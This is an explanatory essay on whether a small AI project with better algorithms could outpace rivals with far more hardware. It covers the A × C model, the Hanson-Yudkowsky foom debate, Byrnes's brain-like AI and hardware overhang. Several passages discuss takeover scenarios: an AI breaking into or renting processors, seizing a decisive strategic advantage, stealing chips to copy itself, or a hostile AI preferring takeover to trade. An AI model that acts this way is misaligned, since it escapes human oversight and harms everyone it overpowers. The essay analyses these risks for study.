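# Could One Early AI Outpace a Much Larger Pool of Computers? Head Starts, Limits of Optimisation and Hardware Overhang

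## What would it mean for one AI to outpace a larger pool of computers?

How much an AI system can do depends on its hardware and software. Better software can make up for less hardware, at least up to a point, so researchers have long asked whether a single system, or the project that owns it, could get ahead of rivals with far more computers by finding better algorithms first. The answer affects how widely control over advanced AI would spread. If hardware matters more, the leaders will be whoever can pay for the most chips, and others can spot them early because large data centres are hard to hide. But a much smaller project might take the lead with little warning if algorithms matter more.

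Suppose a project has the world's best algorithms and one data centre to run them in, the largest in the world. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) identify the largest as Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. They estimate that it has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which they put at 81,000 H100-equivalents (with a range of 36,000 to 141,000). One H100-equivalent is the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip; Huawei's 910C chip counts for about 0.76 and Nvidia's newer B200 for about 2.5. Colossus 2 would then have roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

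More than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, totalled about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or about 27% of the world's AI computing capacity (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). That implies a world total of about 44 million. Even the owner of the largest site would therefore face a pool about 40 times the size of its own, and the owner of a site like Horinger would face one more than 500 times as large. These ratios roughly indicate how large a disadvantage better algorithms would have to overcome.

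### Compute, training and inference

Compute is computing hardware in use, and engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measure the amount of work done, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast it is done. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at a precision common in AI work. A site with 1.1 million of them could in principle perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the order of magnitude of a very large training run, in about a day. In practice the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the job would take several days.

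Training is the process of building a model. For a language model, Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it has two main stages: pretraining, in which the model learns from a vast body of text, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Inference means running the finished model, and each running copy is called an instance.

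If a project uses its chips for inference, it can run a very large number of AI instances. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI has enough inference hardware to generate about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction, and they assume that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

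### Algorithmic efficiency and the A × C model

Algorithmic efficiency, or A, is how much a system achieves per unit of compute, relative to a chosen baseline. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) measures it by the compute needed to reach a certain level of performance, so a new algorithm that reaches that level with a third of the compute is three times as efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes algorithmic efficiency, which is performance per FLOP, from hardware price performance, which is FLOP per dollar. Cheaper chips therefore let a project buy more compute for the same money but don't change its A.

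Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up figures to show how a company might measure a gain in A. In 2026 the company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It knows how the performance of its 2025 algorithms rises with compute, so it can work out that those algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to do equally well. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ gives a gain of a little over three.

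The simplest model of the contest multiplies the two quantities. Effective compute is A × C, where C is the compute a project has. Better algorithms then act exactly as if the project had bought more chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the labour that AI systems can supply as this same product, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use it for inference. If the leader has efficiency A₁ and compute C₁, and the rivals have A₂ and C₂, the leader is ahead when

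A₁ × C₁ > A₂ × C₂, or equivalently A₁ / A₂ > C₂ / C₁.

In words, the leader's efficiency ratio has to exceed the rivals' hardware ratio.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader has 100,000 chips and the pool has 1,000,000, so the hardware ratio is 10. If the leader's software achieves 20 times as much per FLOP as the pool's, its effective compute equals that of 2,000,000 chips running the pool's software, twice what the pool has. With an efficiency ratio of 5, it would equal that of 500,000 chips, half what the pool has.

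The example assumes that the pool acts as a unit and that the efficiency ratio stays fixed. If ten owners instead hold 100,000 chips each and do not work together, the leader has as much hardware as any of them and is 20 times ahead of each. If the rivals' efficiency doubles every year while the leader's does not improve, the ratio falls from 20 to 10 in one year, and the pool as a whole has caught up. Any single owner would need a little over four years.

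### Three meanings of "outpace"

Saying that one AI could outpace the rest of the world could mean that it would solve a given problem sooner, improve itself faster, or gain power over everyone else. A system can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

Which side solves a problem first depends heavily on the kind of problem. Suppose the leader has 100,000 chips and 20-fold better software, while the pool has a million chips. If the task is to break a cipher that yields only to trying every key, the better software doesn't help, so the efficiency ratio for this task is 1. The pool tests ten times as many keys per second and finishes in about a tenth of the time. If the task is instead a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the step before, most of the pool's chips sit idle, and the leader finishes first if its algorithm needs fewer steps.

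A project can improve faster than the pool while still behind it. In the earlier case, the efficiency ratio is 5 and the leader in algorithms has half the pool's effective compute. If the leader's efficiency doubles every three months and the pool's doubles every year, the leader draws level after four months and has four times the pool's effective compute after twelve. Conversely, a system may beat the pool on every current problem even though its own algorithms have stopped improving.

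A lead in time also matters more when improvement is faster. A rival three months behind lags by a factor of about 1.2 if efficiency doubles once a year, but by a factor of eight if it doubles every month. This is why Ord expects AI systems that help to build their successors to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all competitors. It is much harder to infer from A × C, because it depends on what the AI can bring about outside the data centre. Chan and colleagues think that a state might turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one if AI progress sped up dramatically, and they give cyberspace as an example. They also list things that might prevent this: experiments take time, specialised materials need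 supply chains, the leader's capabilities may spread to others, and rivals who see the danger may threaten or take preemptive action. So a project could be the first to solve every scientific problem it takes on, and improve faster than anyone else, yet still be unable to overpower a country with an army. But it might not need to be ahead in every field. A large enough lead in one, such as breaking into computer systems, could conceivably matter more than the pool's advantage in all the others.

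### Why A is not one number

The discussion so far has assumed that a project has the same value of A for every task. This simplification is convenient, but it fails in several ways.

More efficient inference lets a project run more instances of the same model, while more efficient training lets it build a more capable model on the same chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how A should weigh these two kinds of efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats them separately and bases its efficiency estimate mainly on inference, whereas earlier work used pretraining.

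The difference matters because more workers and better workers are not interchangeable. Ord points out that a model in which A measures efficiency describes an explosion of labour but leaves out any growth in intelligence. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If the leader's system can find a proof that no number of the rivals' instances would find, no amount of extra hardware will let the rivals catch up on that task, and the rule that compares A₁ / A₂ with C₂ / C₁ gives the wrong answer.

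A also depends on how capability is measured. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss leaves out. To avoid choosing a single test, the research group Epoch AI combines some 40 benchmarks into one capability score, though it concedes that a single number is "over-simplified". From this score, it estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

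Scale is probably the most awkward complication for a small project. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single multiplier with a function, f(C). If the old algorithm uses compute C, the new one matches it with C / f(C). The paper compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at the lower of two performance levels and 29 times at the higher one. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute in use in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a figure of about 77. That figure is less certain because the experiments used small models, but it is clear enough that the new design was worth more to developers with more compute.

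This means that A₁ and C₁ are not independent when the rivals are unequal in size. Davidson gives the example, again with invented numbers, of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A small project that discovered it would gain almost nothing, but a large rival could copy it and gain a lot. Other techniques work better at small scale. Whitfill and Wu note that algorithms which suit a small model may be bad for a large one, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites evidence that filtering the training data helps when compute is scarce and hurts when it is plentiful. A small project could therefore have a real lead at its own scale, based on techniques that would be of no use to its larger rivals.

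The measured rate of progress can also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that use a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token, and let the compute for each new model grow exponentially. Efficiency relative to the LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but relative to ordinary Transformers it stays at a constant factor of two, so the growth rate is zero. In a race, the relevant baseline is what rivals are running now, so a high rate of progress since 2012 is little guide to the distance between two projects in 2026.

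The hardware side of the formula is only a little easier to measure, because the size of a pool also depends on the job. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

### What the answer depends on

Two ratios matter most at any given moment. The first is the leader's advantage in efficiency, on the task and at the scale in question. The second is the rivals' advantage in hardware, counting only those who act together. How large the efficiency ratio can become depends on how far present algorithms are from the best that mathematics and physics allow. How much of the rivals' hardware is useful depends on the task's serial depth, which is the number of steps that must be done one after another however many machines are available.

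Other quantities determine how the lead changes. The return to research effort, r, is above 1 if self-improvement on fixed hardware speeds up and below 1 if it fades. Ord adds the generation time, which is how long an AI takes to produce its successor. Spillover works against the leader by spreading its advances to rivals through publication, imitation, hiring or theft. The starting hardware also matters. If the world already has enough chips to run many powerful AIs before anyone has the software for them, a condition known as hardware overhang, whoever finds that software first could grow very quickly by getting hold of more machines, and so could any rival who copies it.

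## Why do some expect a small project to overtake the world, and others not?

Much of the disagreement goes back to a series of blog posts that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and each man's comments on the other's. Yudkowsky expected that an AI would at some point go from unremarkable to far smarter than anything else on Earth within weeks or even hours, which he called going "foom". Most critics objected to the speed, but Hanson mainly objected to the idea that the change would happen in one place. He could imagine AI making the economy grow very quickly, but he expected many firms to share in the growth.

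Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the best ones to itself until it can undercut almost every industry. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds, or a single one, should do any better. Yudkowsky gave reasons based on how insights arrive, what happens when a system can rewrite itself, and whether a project's advances spread to other projects.

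### Do insights come in lumps?

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky uses "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge, such as calculus, that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. He contrasts it with imaginary animals that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on, without ever evolving general addition. Programmers with such an insight into intelligence could gain a sudden advantage over rivals who are still collecting special cases.

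Yudkowsky's main evidence was the human brain. It is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same anatomy, yet only humans build computers. Four chimpanzees together couldn't do a human's job. If AI designs differ in the same way, a larger pool of computers running the worse design can't make up the difference. He admitted that the comparison was only suggestive, since evolution had millions of years to add many small improvements.

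Hanson replied that most tools need thousands of small insights, which build up in a large community of makers and users. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten article, illustrates Hanson's view with gears, which led to steam engines and then railways. Hanson also distinguished an AI's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, meaning the many small features that developers can add or swap one at a time. If AI improves mostly by accumulating content, a clever architecture gives a project only a small lead. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture.

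Neither Hanson's view nor Yudkowsky's fits what happened next very well. Developers trained one general architecture, the Transformer, on huge amounts of fairly raw text, and got much further than Hanson expected. But he had also said that an AI would need to inherit much of what humans already know, and the text contained that knowledge. Yudkowsky dismissed neural networks, and plans to run them on a computer as powerful as the brain without first understanding intelligence, but AI companies then did something rather like this. The Transformer was arguably the kind of large insight he had in mind, but Gundlach and colleagues found that it most benefited developers with the most compute.

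### What happens when an AI rewrites itself?

A bond that pays $10 a year gives its owner $20 after two years and $30 after three, provided the owner spends the money as it comes in. The total grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, growth depends on how much there already is:

dy/dt = my, which gives y = eᵐᵗ when y starts at 1.

Yudkowsky thought that human progress had so far resembled a bond whose owner reinvests some of the proceeds. People used earlier gains to make further ones but never changed the brain itself, whereas an AI could redesign itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of an AI asked to find a better algorithm for storing memories. If the AI uses the old algorithm itself, it can install the new one and then work on the next problem with a better mind.

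He expected such a loop either to stop after a few improvements or to accelerate sharply. A compiler that speeds up other programs can speed itself up once, perhaps by 50%, but running it on itself again brings no further gain. Eurisko, an early AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, made a few improvements and then stalled. At the other extreme is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. At a k of 0.9994 the reaction would have died away, but at 1.0006 the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. For an AI, the equivalent of k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

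More hardware might also push an AI past the threshold. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a system on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned changes. It then rents, or breaks into, ten thousand times as many processors. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, the changes take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement benefits from the extra machines.

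The equation doesn't separate slow growth from fast growth because, as a reader of *Hard Takeoff* pointed out, m can take any value. If m is 0.05 a year, y doubles every 14 years, and if m is 50, it doubles every five days. Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could call a gradual takeoff unlikely when he had given up on predicting its course mathematically. Yudkowsky answered that you can estimate how small a target is without knowing where a particular object will land. He considered the range of speeds that people would experience as gradual a narrow target, and saw no reason why a machine would hit it. That is a fair point about a machine working alone, but an AI starts out in a human economy, where people train it, build its chips and pay for its electricity, all at human speed.

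Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive for a different reason. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed each other up, yet total growth is still usually a steady exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model with just two factors that speed each other up can show growth accelerating to infinity if it ignores diminishing returns. Hanson thought history suggested watching for another jump within a century, to growth a hundred or a thousand times faster, but he had in mind a transition of the whole world over several years. How strongly returns diminish is partly an empirical question, and later growth models of self-improvement are attempts to answer it with the number r.

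### Would the leader share, or need to?

Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff depends on AI systems being bad at trading what they learn. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, their thoughts are effectively in different languages, even if they run the same code. The problem is worse if their designs differ. In 2008 nobody who wrote a new AI program could buy ready-made knowledge for it, so he expected one system's improvements not to spread to others.

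A leader might not want to trade. Commenting on Hanson's post *Total Tech Wars*, Yudkowsky gave made-up payoffs for a hostile AI with a decisive lead, which would get 10 from sharing and trading but 1,000 from taking over. He thought that with some technologies, probably including nanotechnology, sharing would keep any one participant from dominating. With AI, he expected "upward cliffs", where even a project that had shared everything until yesterday could make one more discovery that let it take over.

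Hanson thought this underrated how much everyone depends on everyone else. New technologies appear in many incompatible forms and then settle on common standards, and those who stick with odd ones tend to fall behind. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but connected groups do too, and they remain far ahead. He also warned that competition over any technology can look like a fight to the death if each side expects the other to treat it as one. Yudkowsky suggested that a clever AI could order a few custom proteins by post and build an industry from them. Hanson replied that this assumed extreme intelligence in a "week-old box" that was supposed to outdo the rest of the world.

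On trade between AI developers, Hanson has been closer to the truth so far. Developers now routinely download someone else's trained model and adapt it, which is very close to the ready-made knowledge Yudkowsky had in mind. This doesn't settle the matter, because Yudkowsky was talking about AIs that redesign themselves, and the leading companies don't give away their best models. Hanson's argument also works better for goods than for secrets. A project that made its own chips and electricity would be very poor, but a project can buy both and still keep its algorithms secret.

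### Worse versions come first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later argued for a gradual takeoff in his essay *Takeoff Speeds*, without relying much on trade. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. If that system is already valuable, people will invest in it and use it widely, so the world will already have changed when the more powerful one arrives. Christiano therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, so the economy would be growing at about 19% a year well before it grew at 100%.

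The argument is also about how much a latecomer could still gain. Yudkowsky and Christiano use the term "free energy" for unexploited opportunities, such as profitable trades, badly defended computers and chips for rent at low prices. If thousands of companies already run fairly good AI, they will have taken the profits, secured the computers and bid up the rents, leaving a better system fewer opportunities to grow. Gradual progress also gives rivals more chances to copy. If a 20-fold lead in efficiency consists of about sixteen successive gains of 20%, the rest of the world can notice and imitate each of them.

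But this argument assumes that the worse version is useful. Fermi's reactor was of little use as a source of power one layer before it was complete, and most of an engineer's brain would be useless to a company that needs an engineer. So the argument is strong for technologies that improve gradually, but weak for those that do almost nothing until they work.

### A brain in a box in a basement

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks AI will be a technology of the second sort. By the time he wrote *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), most of his colleagues regarded the small-project scenario as very unlikely or already refuted, but he still believes in it. He doesn't expect large language models ever to become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than humans at figuring things out in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come from a different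 kind of learning algorithm, and he thinks a small group could build it with little hardware and without Yudkowsky's loop of self-improvement.

Byrnes mainly argues that such an algorithm already exists in the human cortex. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from a random state. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution did not have long to revise them after humans and chimpanzees diverged. Yet humans have used this one algorithm to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the savannah. They also don't need a new research project for every job. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control with a few hours of practice. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish)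 core of intelligence", and that AI researchers must be missing something important, since no neuroscientist can yet write it down as a working program.

He guesses that one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a good home computer, would be enough to train human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. He also puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten H100 chips at full speed could do that in 23 days, which roughly agrees with the "couple weeks" he expects training to take. His numbers come mostly from his views about what the brain computes, and other estimates of the brain's efficiency differ widely.

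Under the A × C rule, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would not let a group with ten H100s overtake the world, which has about 44 million, or 4.4 million times as many. Byrnes can ignore this ratio only because he thinks no amount of the old kind of AI can do what the new kind does. If he is right, the world's other chips are no defence, and the new AI could rent or steal them to run more copies of itself. He also expects tens of thousands of groups to have enough hardware to train such a system, so governments would gain little from watching the large data centres.

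Byrnes's boldest claim is that getting from an algorithm that seems irrelevant to one that is superintelligent might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. The AI 2027 scenario, which assumes that language models lead to superintelligence, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes attributes the difference to the way language models learn. They imitate human text, which makes them useful early but limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like AI would instead have to learn from nothing, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Most of the difficulty would be in getting it to understand anything at all. After that, more neurons, faster chips and many copies would take it well past human level. He expects the step from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence to take two years or less, and he doesn't rule out that it could happen in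 a single training run.

He answers Christiano the same way. A worse version of the new AI would exist, but language models would do everything better, so nobody would buy it and it would use up none of the gains available to a better version. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 formula, intelligence improves at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. People who expect a fast takeoff from language models usually think that effort will rise sharply because AIs will do the research, while Byrnes thinks that the difficulty will fall sharply. In July 2026 he added that language models may seem to need a long series of small improvements because they depend so heavily on data and compute, and that a brain-like system would not need such a series.

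### What his critics said

In the most detailed reply to the post, a commenter applies Christiano's argument to the brain-like AI that Byrnes has in mind. The first working version won't be the most efficient one. It might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, but someone with a large cluster could still run it. The commenter therefore expects such a cluster to be automating big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers could also make the early version useful sooner than Byrnes expects by combining it with a language model or training it to imitate people.

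A simple core idea may still take a long time to find or perfect. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, but researchers still needed many years to get from there to present systems. Go programs also took years to progress from the level of ordinary players to that of champions. Even for AlphaZero, the commenter estimates that going from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best one, a climb of about 5.5 standard deviations among human players, would take 30 to 300 times more compute. In other fields, the commenter expects ten times the compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations near the top of the human range. At that rate, the same climb would take almost 40,000 times more compute.

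Other readers disagreed about whether a better algorithm exists. One pointed to several newer designs, including Mamba and RWKV, that match the Transformer without clearly beating it, and took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Another answered that the designs may all share the same limitation. A third thought the timing somewhat favoured Byrnes, because many more people will soon be able to experiment with as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A run of that size cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later.

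A small project's chances seem to depend most on how efficient the first version of the new algorithm is. If it starts out inefficient, whoever owns the most chips can use it first, and the small project has to wait. Byrnes's argument therefore requires the algorithm to be efficient almost from the start, or the owners of large clusters to overlook it for a year or two. They might overlook it, as he compares its likely status to that of probabilistic programming today, a niche with a few enthusiasts. But the cortex shows only that an efficient algorithm is possible, and is very weak evidence of how efficient the first imitation will be.

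### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Byrnes argued that a much better kind of AI could be possible even though nobody had found it yet. He gave examples of good ideas that came late, such as wheels on suitcases, and pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. He didn't think this meant that the proof had to be enormously complicated, since many proofs that are elegant in hindsight took a great deal of work to discover.

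In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's language model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

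This counts against what Byrnes expected of language models. He had classed them with search engines and code editors, "as opposed to an autonomous researcher akin to humans", and doubted that they would get much beyond what people already know. Claude had help, so it was not fully autonomous, but it outpaced mathematicians to a proof that nobody already knew. Byrnes may still be right that language models will never become superintelligent. Mathematics is unusually easy to practise because a computer can check every step of a proof, so success there may not carry over to his own example of what they can't do, which was to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

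The result is an ambiguous analogy for a short but elusive solution. The proof first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate computer checks that confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version posted five days after the first. Lean proofs include steps that a mathematician would skip, so neither figure shows how long the central idea is, but the second version is more than 200 times shorter. If AI algorithms are similar, the first one that works will be far bulkier than necessary, as Byrnes's critic predicted.

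The proof is no evidence against a kind of AI that needs less computing power. It doesn't change what the cortex can do, and Byrnes gave the new algorithm 5 to 25 years to arrive, so its absence in late 2026 doesn't count against him. But language models now seem more likely to find that algorithm than they did in 2025, when Byrnes doubted that they would and said that he might not care if they did, because he was more worried about what came afterwards. If they do find it, that would help a large pool considerably against a small project, because a company with a million chips can set far more copies of a model to work on the problem and has enough chips to run an inefficient first version.

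If full-scale training takes ten H100s for three weeks, the world's present hardware could also run more than four million candidate algorithms at once. The small project's best hope is then an idea that its rivals wouldn't think of trying.

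## What is hardware overhang, and when would it make progress sudden?

Hardware overhang means that the chips to run many powerful AIs exist before the software does. It could make a takeoff sudden because building chips and data centres, the slowest step, would already be done. A project that develops the software can go from one instance to thousands as fast as it can copy files and get access to the machines.

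The number of instances that could run at once is

N = H / h,

where H is the hardware available and h is the hardware that one instance needs. Writers use the word "overhang" for several different reasons why N might be large. In the original sense, H keeps growing for years while researchers fail to find the software. Others mean that h suddenly falls because someone has found an algorithm that needs only a fraction of the hardware its predecessors needed. Byrnes's brain-like AI is an extreme case: if a gaming GPU can run one instance, the world's chips could run tens of millions. The word can also refer to the gap between training and inference. Training a model may occupy a whole data centre for months, but one instance of the finished model needs only a few chips, so the developer can run a great many on the machines it used for training.

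The distinction between these matters because they give different amounts of warning. Anyone can track the growth of H by counting chips, and a developer can estimate before a training run how many instances it will be able to run afterwards. A fall in h is harder to foresee because it depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.

### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg, of Oxford, set out the classic argument in a conference talk in October 2010, which Sandberg summarised on his blog the next day in *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010). "Singularity" here means much the same as takeoff. They started from a common forecast that computers as powerful as a brain would be cheap by about 2040, human-level AI would follow within 30 years, and an intelligence explosion would come by 2070. Critics usually attacked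 the step from hardware to AI, and Shulman and Sandberg thought they had a point. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Perhaps AI was short of ideas, which are hard to hurry. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't beat a thousand people working for ten, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

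Sandberg then considered what would follow if either hardware or software were the bottleneck. If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough computer. The AI will take up nearly all of the computer, leaving no room for copies, so at first the takeoff can go only as fast as hardware improves. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will have kept improving long after it was good enough, so whoever finally finds the software can run many copies at once, or a faster or larger version, and the takeoff is sharp. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early, gradual takeoff and pessimists a late, sudden one. He found it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

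Suppose the largest computer a project can afford is able to run one human-level AI in 2030, but nobody has the software until 2040. If capacity doubles every two years, the number of copies it can run in 2040 is

N = 2^(10/2) = 2⁵ = 32.

If the software had been ready in 2030, the project would have had one instance then, two in 2032 and 32 in 2040, the same number as it has in 2040 with the delay. The delay doesn't produce more AI at any given date, and it gives people ten fewer years to get used to it. After 2040 the number doubles every two years in both cases, unless the AIs improve their own software.

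Thirty-two human-level researchers would not transform the world, since many university departments have more. At this rate of growth, it would take 20 doublings, or a delay of 40 years, to make room for a million instances. But AI hardware now grows much faster. Li found that the world's raw AI compute grew 2.6-fold in one year, and ten years at that pace would make room for about 14,000 instances. Much of this growth comes from higher spending, so it may not last ten years.

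The argument is weakest where it assumes that the software arrives all at once. If an AI half as useful appears in 2035, people will run it on the spare machines, and the world will have five years to adapt before the full version arrives. Christiano makes this point when he argues that worse versions come first, and it means that takeoff could be both late and smooth. Sandberg's sudden scenario requires a long period of disappointing results before a final insight makes everything work. Whether an overhang leads to a jump therefore depends at least as much on how useful the second-best software is as on the number of chips.

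Sandberg considered the late, sudden case the more dangerous one. Societies would be unprepared, and the advantage of moving first would tempt developers to neglect safety. He wondered about bringing forward brain emulation, the simulation of a scanned human brain, because it might be limited by hardware and so arrive before a large overhang had built up. He also mentioned slowing Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, but doubted that anyone would want to. (Pausing AI development while chip production continues might have the opposite effect and add to the overhang.)

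### Why training changes the argument

Shulman and Sandberg assumed that just running the first human-level AI would strain its owner's hardware. That would be true of an early brain emulation, which needs no training, but a language model needs more hardware to train than to run.

Developers seem to be spending about as much on hardware as they can. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. By the 2010 argument, hardware looks scarce, so takeoff should be gradual. But when a training run ends, the chips it used are free to run the trained model.

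Some arithmetic shows how large the gap is. A model generates each token with about 2 FLOP per active parameter, the parameters being the numbers that training adjusts. Learning from a token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each one. If the model has P parameters and learns from D tokens, then

training compute ≈ 6PD, and compute per generated token ≈ 2P.

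Dividing the first by the second cancels out the size of the model and gives 3D, so the compute that trained the model could generate three times as many tokens as the model learned from. If D is 30 trillion, an invented but plausible figure, that is 90 trillion tokens. Chan and colleagues use 500,000 tokens for a day of a researcher's work, which makes this 180 million researcher-days. If training took 90 days, the same chips could then do the work of two million researchers for the next 90 days. Chips usually do less useful work per second when generating text than when training, and at a third of the efficiency they could do the work of about 670,000 researchers.

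Reinforcement learning adds to the compute needed to train a model without changing the compute needed to generate each token, so it widens the gap between training and running the model. Longer reasoning before each answer narrows that gap, because the model uses more tokens for the same work.

A developer that had used every chip it could afford would still have a very large workforce on the day training ended. This is a better reason to expect a jump than Shulman and Sandberg's, since it doesn't require software to lag ten years behind hardware. But Christiano's objection applies here too. If the previous model was almost as good, the developer already had hundreds of thousands of researchers, and the new model is only a modest improvement on them.

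### How many researchers could today's chips run?

The estimate of 20 million researchers for OpenAI ranges from 2 million to 200 million because Chan and colleagues allow for anything from 50,000 to 5 million tokens per researcher-day. They took the method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), which estimates the supply of tokens from OpenAI's computing hardware. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference. If these run at 5% to 30% of their peak speed, they perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate based on the number of ChatGPT messages came to 20 trillion.

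It is harder to say how many tokens are worth a day of human work. The answer depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Supply per day | Use per worker per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research benchmark (Chan and colleagues) | 10 trillion tokens | 500,000 tokens | 20 million |
| Speed of human thought (Epoch AI) | 19 trillion tokens | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Software tasks (Epoch AI) | 19 trillion tokens | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
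| Computing power of a brain (Epoch AI) | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the middle two rows into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The last row is much lower because it assumes that a digital worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s around the clock, as a brain might. A language model that generates 500,000 tokens a day at 300 billion FLOP each uses almost 600 times less compute.

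None of these workers can yet do all of a researcher's job. Epoch AI counts workers only on tasks that present models can already do, while Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's models. This large assumption may well be wrong at first. If the first such system costs 100 times as much, the estimate of 20 million researchers for OpenAI falls to 200,000.

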